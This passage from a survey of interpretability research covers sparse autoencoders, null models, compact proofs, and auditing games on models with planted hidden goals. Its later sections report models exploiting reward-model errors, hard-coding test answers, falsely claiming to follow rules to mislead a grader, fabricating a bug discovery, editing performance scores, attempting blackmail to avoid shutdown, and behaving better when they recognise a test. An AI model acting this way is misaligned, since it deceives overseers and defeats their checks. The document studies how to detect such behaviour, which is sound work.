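A larger dictionary leaves less unexplained, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their results for GPT-4, where n is the number of latents and k is the number active at once:

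unexplained variance = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 32 active latents out of 16 million, the two terms come to about 0.10 and 0.20. A larger dictionary shrinks the first term but not the second, so about 20% of the variance would remain unexplained however many latents the researchers added. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the dictionaries they trained. They suggest the remainder could contain other kinds of structure or unstructured noise. Curves such as the one for character counts may account for part of it, but nobody knows how much.

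Rare concepts are probably another part of what remains unexplained. In the artificial data that Korznikov and colleagues used to test sparse autoencoders, the most common features were active on about 1 example in 16 and the rarest on about 1 in 300,000. The autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features, and even the best design, TopK, found just 43% of the total. For people looking for rare dangerous behaviour, this is a bigger concern than the average error.

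Labels can also make coverage look better than it is. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the label "stop" had received a high score for it. Suppose a text contains "stop" 100 times, 10 of them after "don't" or "can't". The label predicts that the feature will respond all 100 times. This includes all 10 real cases, so recall is perfect, but the other 90 predictions are wrong, so precision is 10%. Precision takes much more compute to measure than recall, because it requires checking many places where the feature is inactive.

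### Finding features where nothing was learned

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found points in the brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

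In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights. They had a language model label a sample of the autoencoders' latents, then tested whether the labels could be used to identify the tokens that activated each latent. In the larger models, the labels for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained models.

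These labels may still be correct. If "coffee" always enters a random network as the same vector, the network will turn it into fairly consistent vectors, and an autoencoder can find a latent for them. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the labels did little better than chance. The scores for the random copies therefore came from patterns in the text, which a network can pass on without having learned anything.

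Trained and random models did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. A good label is therefore weak evidence of a learned concept if the latent responds to a single word, and stronger evidence if it responds to something that many different words can express.

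Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They fixed parts of it at random values, or let them change only slightly, and trained the rest on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones, and did about as well when researchers used the latents to edit the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

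However, one of the restrictions let each dictionary direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 along any new direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, so an autoencoder could learn a good deal within this limit. The comparison still shows that the usual scores hardly differ between a dictionary that was free to find the right directions and one that wasn't.

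### Rival explanations of the same network

Dictionaries differ even when trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that set an autoencoder's starting weights. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their features. The original ReLU design was more stable across seeds than TopK.

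The features that change from seed to seed matter less than the 30% figure suggests. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another dictionary. Stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions, while unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

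Groups of unstable features were often reproducible even though the individual features were not. Two dictionaries can divide the same plane of activations along different sets of directions, with neither set more correct. In such cases the plane is reproducible, but the individual directions a researcher labels may depend on the random seed.

Circuits have the same problem, but here it arises because networks often contain backups. Suppose units A and B both copy the input x, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If we keep either unit and hold the other at 0, the output is still always right. Each unit alone is therefore a complete circuit of the smallest possible size, so we can't use accuracy or simplicity to decide which one is "the" circuit.

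A different intervention shows that both answers are incomplete. If we keep x at 0 and set only A to 1, the output changes to 1, so B can't be the whole circuit. Setting only B to 1 rules out A in the same way. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour, including in random networks. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many remained after the researchers selected for both accuracy and small size.

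### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. They should first state which questions the explanation must answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure its errors. They should then report the average error, how much the explanation changes with different seeds and data, and whether other explanations do equally well. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them.

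Every such claim also needs a null model, a system that lacks whatever the researcher claims to have found. For a probe, this could be the same network with new random weights. The researcher runs the whole method on many such networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks tested)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. If 7 out of 100 do, p = 8/101, or about 0.079, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

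The paper applied this test to BERT, an older language model. Linear probes on every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But no layer's probe did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of BERT. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers' probes did significantly better than those on the random versions.

BERT may still represent sentiment, but the test shows that these probes are poor evidence of anything it learned about sentiment. Even a random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" often indicate the review's sentiment. Researchers can use other null models to answer other questions. For example, they can randomise one layer to see whether it matters, or use a partly trained model to find out when an ability appeared.

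A null model can't show which of two circuits in the same trained network is the better explanation, because both may do far better than chance. To choose between them, researchers need interventions for which the two circuits predict different results, as with A and B. Running fewer tests never helps, because it only makes explanations more likely to score equally well.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

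*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets a stricter standard. It uses an explanation of a model to prove that the model reaches at least a certain accuracy. The explanation is better if the proof is shorter or the guaranteed accuracy is higher. Running the model on every input proves its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but that proof is enormous. Understanding the model makes it possible to skip cases. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a vague explanation gives a weak guarantee.

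They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no feed-forward layers. The head gave a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of one in its value, then copied what it attended to, so the largest number usually dominated.

Running a model on all 64⁴ inputs (about 17 million) gives its exact accuracy. The table compares this exhaustive proof with shorter ones, with results averaged over the 151 models.

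| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without moving shared terms together | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first. It relies on a property of these models that lets it check simpler inputs in place of more complicated ones. For the input 3, 17, 40, 25, it is enough to show that the model is right on inputs such as 3, 3, 40, 25 and 17, 17, 40, 25.

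The last two rows show how worst-case assumptions can ignore what a researcher knows. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The sum is always 0. But a proof that finds the lowest value of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, so it can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on y can combine the shared terms first and get the right answer. In the real models, the same step doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

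Shorter proofs gave better guarantees for models that fitted the explanation more closely, as we would expect if the method measures understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanisms for both accuracy and simplicity.

The main obstacle is small errors with no apparent structure. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, each simplification introduced only a small error. But the guarantee had to allow for the worst possible combination of these errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, so the guarantee became worthless. In the real model the errors don't build up in this way, and there may be no short explanation of why. A failed proof can therefore mean that the standard is too strict, and Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle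 for guarantees about typical cases.

### Ten weights, 32 weights, 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund that work, uses such a relaxed standard. ARC counts an explanation as good if it makes it possible to accurately estimate the network's performance from its weights, without trial runs. In 2026 ARC's *AlgZoo* released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand networks fully.

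The best-studied of these networks read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The smallest has two neurons and ten weights, and reads only two numbers, a and b. ARC used its analysis to write a perfect version by hand, in which the neurons end up holding ReLU(b − a) and ReLU(a − b). For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The first neuron is active only when b is larger, so the network outputs the first position, where a is.

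The trained network does nearly the same, except that the weights on a and b are out of balance by about one part in 2,000. ARC used this imbalance to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this precisely from trial runs would take tens of thousands of runs.

To judge whether this is full understanding, ARC measures, in bits, how much surprise the explanation depends on. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds 1 bit. The signs and sizes of the weights added 18 bits. Two pairs of numbers were equal to within one part in 2,048, and each pair added 11 bits, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the amount of selection that training did, and 40 bits of selection is plausible for such a small network.

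The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC "more-or-less" understands it, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as it could with trial runs.

The next network has 16 neurons and 432 weights, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and others compare the latest number with earlier maximums. ARC then used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network are densely connected, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to those in its own design, so the design didn't fully explain how the trained network does the task.

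ARC's challenge is to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as precisely as trial runs can with the same compute. This is hard because running the network on 10,000 random inputs already gives the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Volunteers have since described much more of the network's behaviour, including a spiral path the activations follow as the network reads the list. ARC asked one volunteer to turn the description into an estimate, which would mean deducing such patterns from the weights instead of observing them.

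ARC now hopes to start with random networks and adapt its methods to each step of training until they work on trained ones. Random weights are easier to reason about because their individual effects tend to average out. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes a method that tracks how each layer changes the distribution of its inputs. On wide random networks, its estimates are more accurate than those from trial runs using the same number of arithmetic operations, although in practice a few minor operations take most of the running time. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, so ARC has opened a contest to find a better one, with a planned prize pool of at least $100,000. The first round uses networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

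### How much is enough?

These results could be a reason to work harder on full understanding or to stop aiming for it. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team led by Nanda announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and measure its progress on concrete tasks. The team had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from testing whether autoencoders helped with particular tasks.

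The team's best example came from Anthropic, whose standard tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction that represented this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They found a serious fault in the tests without having to explain the rest of the network.

A critic replied that judging research by its foreseeable uses discourages the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Others answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. The DeepMind team claimed only that its new approach looked more promising, not that ambitious work was useless or should stop.

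Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's autoencoder, defended the ambitious goal of full understanding. He compared partial methods to adding print statements to a faulty program, where each one reveals a little but the overall picture can mislead. Full understanding would be more like a debugger, which shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once. It matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, such as when a model could be either honest or scheming. Knowing why a safety method works also helps people judge whether it will keep working on future systems. Gao accepts that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, but he considers this useful because weaker tests still leave plenty of room to measure progress.

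The best reply to Gao is that a large model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid this problem, because a complete answer has to rule out any hidden structure in the network that would change the answer. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* adds a comparison with meteorologists, who predict the weather without tracing every molecule.

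Meteorologists can do that because the details of individual molecules mostly average out. Nobody has shown the same for the details that interpretability methods discard. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details affect large-scale behaviour. If this worked, researchers could leave part of a network unexplained and still put a limit on how much that part affects the network's behaviour. So far it is a research agenda, with no tool for large models.

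How much of a model needs to be explained depends on whether someone wants to find a problem or rule one out. The 8% result is informative even if most of Sonnet 4.5 remains unexplained. But a claim that a model has no hidden plan covers the whole model, including the unexplained part, and no current method can support such a claim for a large model. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's new executive director calls its attempt to find and use complete mechanistic explanations "an ambitious bet".

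In October 2026 Cammarata argued that the outlook was far better than many had feared, because researchers could study a network's own neurons and use AI agents to test explanations on a large scale. That month Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about advanced AI, set a higher standard than readable neurons, which was enough detail to predict a network's thoughts in advance. This has a clear advantage over labelling activations afterwards, because a prediction can turn out wrong even where a vague label could be stretched to fit whatever happened.

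Running a copy of the network predicts its activations perfectly but explains nothing. The prediction would have to come from an explanation much simpler than the network, and such an explanation may not exist for everything a network does. Goodfire's neuron descriptions meet a small part of this requirement. They predict the strong activations of one neuron at a time fairly well, but the predicting model has to see the text first, and the rest of the network runs as usual.

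## Trying the tools on models with a known hidden goal

Researchers can't check a description of a model's goals without knowing what the goals are, and nobody knows this for an ordinary trained model. They therefore make models whose goals they do know. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to pursue a secret goal, then gives it to investigators who have to work out what the goal is.

Organisers can also use an auditing game to compare tools. They give several investigators the same model, vary what each may use, and count how often each succeeds. Some investigators can only chat with the model, while others can also study its activations or search its training data. The organisers have to define success, because it is much easier to notice that a model behaves oddly than to find the reason.

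### A model that exploits its graders

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game. They gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting systematic errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe how training gave it the hidden goal. The first stage included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

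A model that puts chocolate in an omelette might just have picked up a strange habit. To win, an investigator had to find the goal behind the model's habits, which was to exploit errors it had learned about in the reward models.

Three of the four human teams found the hidden goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in the earlier work depended crucially on access to the training data. In a 2025 follow-up, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but they failed with one trained on text that left out the Oxford documents. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A real model's training data may contain no such documents,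 because a bad goal could develop from many examples that never describe it.

### The same game without the training data

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether agents could find the goal without that help. They trained a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into written descriptions, on general text that did not include the Oxford documents. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigating agent because it had no knowledge of the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agent's reports against a fixed rubric.

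Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12–15% of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions for each part of the answer, and found the behaviour described in some of them as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder showed the agents individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

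A single investigation succeeds only 12% of the time, but an auditor can run several. If the runs were independent, ten would have a 72% chance of producing at least one success, compared with at most 26% for agents without the autoencoder. The auditor would then have ten reports with different conclusions and, in a real audit, no rubric to show which was right.

Two features of the experiment may have favoured the autoencoder. First, the researchers had found that the earlier rubric gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to credit it. They checked the new rubric against 22 reports they had marked by hand. Second, the verbalizer, which writes the descriptions, began as a copy of the planted model. It had therefore also learned about the Oxford study, and may sometimes have described the study from memory instead of reading it from an activation.

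The choice of layer mattered too. The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. When another was trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through, its descriptions often included particular preferences but never reward models. This is some evidence that the descriptions depended on the activations and not only on the verbalizer's memory. An auditor who had picked the later layer would probably have missed the motive.

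Training data was still a powerful aid, but agents that could search only the first-stage text did better than agents that could search everything. Agents with all the data looked mainly at the second stage, apparently because they expected a bad goal to come from there. Those with only the first-stage text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. The autoencoder improved results for agents with all the data but was almost a distraction for those with only the first-stage text.

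### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

All these results concern one planted goal. *AuditBench* is a public benchmark with 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, inventing citations about AI safety, and praising the work of Anthropic's researchers while judging other people's work normally.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some copies on 40,000 made-up documents that described the behaviour, and others on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Many of the models confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The other also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and produced models that confessed less often. Combining the two ways of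 planting with the two ways of discouraging confession gave four versions of each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
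|---|---|
| Chat and many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and many samples of the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers whose first words were supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. A second language model writes varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the success rate fell back to about 35%.

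Tools that read or change activations helped only on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, were among the best of these tools, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders added little. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens.

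Some effects were much larger than the averages. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because latents about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that only supply prompts, so even here looking inside the model was not necessary.

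Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. For example, the sparse autoencoder found latents about the format of programming competitions in this model, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued the false confessions. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between a tool's evidence and an agent's use of it may narrow as agents improve.

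Interpretability may still be useful for audits, but these results set a demanding baseline. Evaluations should compare a tool that reads activations with an investigator who has plenty of good prompts, since an auditor without the tool would rely on prompting.

### Other tools on planted models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applied the Jacobian lens to two deliberately misaligned models. One had learned to please biased reward models, and the lens showed "reward" and "bias". The other was disposed to write malicious code, and the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". The paper reports that these signs appeared even on ordinary prompts. Such words are useful leads, but they are easier to recognise for someone who already knows the model's hidden goal.

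An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can also look for what training changed. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on models with backdoors, which misbehave only when a trigger is present, and on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. They also tried it on models that had picked up traits through subliminal learning, from another model's output that didn't openly mention them. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. It would help less with a goal that was already in the earlier version.

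Shone and Dunlap also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor could use neurons in the same way to check a developer's claim to have removed knowledge from a model.

### Does the model think it is in a test?

Even the answer to a yes-or-no question about a real model can be hard to check. Developers want to know whether a model recognises a safety test, because a model that does might behave better in the test than in use. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test. When it doesn't write this, a readout may still suggest that it suspects one, but nobody can observe the belief directly to check the readout.

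Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied conditions that should strengthen or weaken the belief, and checked whether the readout changed too. They took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's transcripts and produced a description of the activation at each token. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and they counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's judgments matched theirs 97% of the time.

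If the grader had an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each description, a transcript with 50 descriptions would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. The grader flagged a far smaller share of ordinary transcripts, so its error rate per description on ordinary text must be well below 3%.

The first comparison was between tests and real use. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Real conversations on Claude's website are a firmer baseline, and Anthropic reports awareness in less than 1% of them. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. It exceeded 5% on 10 of 16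 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a test.

The second manipulation was steering. The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it reduced the awareness. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because the researchers changed the same activations that the autoencoder was reading.

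For the third, Claude rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Across 11 tests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise.

Together, the three manipulations make it likely that the readout tracks something about recognising tests, but they don't show what that recognition consists of. A description that mentions the format of SWE-bench counts as awareness, but a model could know the format well without concluding anything about how it should behave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the percentages as the strength of a belief. The measure depends on how many tokens they sample, and in a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure showed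 less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

Simpler methods might work as well. A researcher could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation had been a test, or train a probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model questioned afterwards can reconsider the whole transcript, and that a deceptive model might lie. But they have not shown that the autoencoder is the only way to detect unspoken awareness.

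### When recognising a test changes the behaviour

Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness. Anthropic later tried something similar with the Jacobian lens in the blackmail test, in which an AI assistant reads emails that reveal an executive's affair, then learns that the executive plans to shut it down that day. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading the emails, the lens showed "leverage", but also "fake" and "fictional".

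The researchers removed the lens directions for these two words and others like them, such as "simulation" and "mock". The share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13, or 7%. In most of the other runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour.

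Removing a direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write that word. Once a model has written that a scenario is a test, that sentence can influence everything it writes next. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of writing that it is one.

### Findings from audits before release

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. These audits had no known hidden goal to check findings against, so the value of each finding depends on what else the researchers could check.

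The best-confirmed finding concerns early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model took the user for a Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the autoencoder's descriptions named the language long before the model used it. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data. This is close to checking the readout against a known answer, because the readout led to a specific prediction that turned out to be true.

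In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph, which traces how features affect the output, supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

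The example from Mythos Preview is more worrying but harder to confirm. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about a grader and wrote the line to mislead it. Anyone reading the code could see that the line was false, but the claim about the motive came from the descriptions.

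The Jacobian lens produced similar leads on Opus 4.6. When the model failed to find a bug in some software, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. In another case, the model edited a file of performance scores instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation". Someone reading the transcripts carefully could have caught both actions, but the readouts could help them decide where to look first.

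According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the autoencoder's claims about a text's general topics were right about 64% of the time, but its claims about quotations or numbers were right only 24% of the time.

### What it means to find nothing

Success on planted goals may overstate what the tools can do on natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that develops over the whole of training might be spread more widely. Planted behaviours also have short descriptions, because somebody wrote them down before training, whereas a natural goal might have no neat description for an investigator to guess.

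A search that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such goals 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one unsuccessful search, the chance falls only to 8.6%. The real detection rate for natural goals is unknown, so an auditor can't say how many unsuccessful searches would be enough. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also warns that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not use the representations that the Jacobian lens can read. And if developers trained a model against what a readout showed, the model might learn to evade the readout.

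## Training networks to be easier to read

The tools described so far work on networks that were trained without regard for whether people could read them. Another option is to restrict training so that the resulting network is easier to read. Cammarata's improvements to InceptionV1, which made its neurons much clearer, suggest that such choices can matter a great deal.

### When a simple model is just as good

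Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). If an explanation matched a model perfectly, it could replace the model. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and nobody knows which cases those are. Rudin concludes that people who make important decisions should use models they can read in the first place.

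Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules had similar error rates:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
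3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest. For everyone else, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS solved this case in under a minute.

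The example is limited evidence about neural networks because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that people could probably read it too if the company published it.

Rudin's general argument is about noisy problems, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For example, of two people with the same age and criminal record, one may be arrested again and the other not, and no model given only age and record can predict both correctly. This limits the accuracy of every model, so many different models do about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin (2025) explains in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that simple functions can often approximate complicated ones, so a large enough set of good models probably contains a simple one.

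Simple models have predicted as well as complicated ones on many problems in which the data fit in a table with meaningful columns. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York, complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. The simpler model also let engineers see how it made its predictions and point out problems in the data.

Rudin doesn't extend the argument to images and language, where complicated neural networks far outperform simpler models. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so noise doesn't limit accuracy much, and a more complicated model can keep improving. Predicting the next word is noisier, since many words could follow, but nobody has found a page of rules that can produce text as good as a language model's. There may be many equally good language models but no short one among them.

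### Concept bottlenecks

For images, one compromise is to make part of the network readable. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues popularised the concept bottleneck, in which a network first predicts a list of named concepts and then uses only that list to give its answer. To identify a bird, for example, it might predict the wing colour and the shape of the beak. People can check these predictions and correct any that are wrong, which may change the answer.

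A concept's score can still carry information that its name doesn't mention. Suppose two species both have red wings. The network could learn to score "red wings" 0.90 for one species and 0.99 for the other, and the final step could use the difference to tell them apart. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces this extra information but often makes the answers less accurate. A bottleneck also needs a list of concepts that is sufficient for the task, and nobody has such a list for everything a language model does.

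### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the network's connections instead of its concepts. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every number in the residual stream. If nearly all the weights are zero, each neuron has only a few connections, and spreading one concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections. Their procedure has five steps.

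1. Train a transformer on Python code. After every update, keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. The share kept falls gradually during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.
2. Choose a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. The researchers wrote 20 such tasks.
3. Prune the model. Every node gets a switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel (one of the numbers a head works with), or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream. Training turns off as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.
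4. Fix each switched-off node at its average over the training text.
5. Run the reverse test, which removes only the circuit and leaves the rest of the model in place.

For quotation marks, the circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel is positive at any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. The first channel determines which token a later attention head attends to, and the second determines what it copies. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

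For example, suppose the text opened with a single mark, the first channel is 1 at the mark and 0 at 20 other tokens, and the query is 8. The attention score is then 8 at the mark and 0 elsewhere. After softmax, the mark gets e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 99%, of the attention. If the second channel is −1 at the mark and 0 elsewhere, the head copies about −0.99 to the last token, and the model closes the text with a single mark.

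The circuit does the task nearly perfectly without the rest of the model. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all, so most of these serve some other purpose. The researchers found that some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

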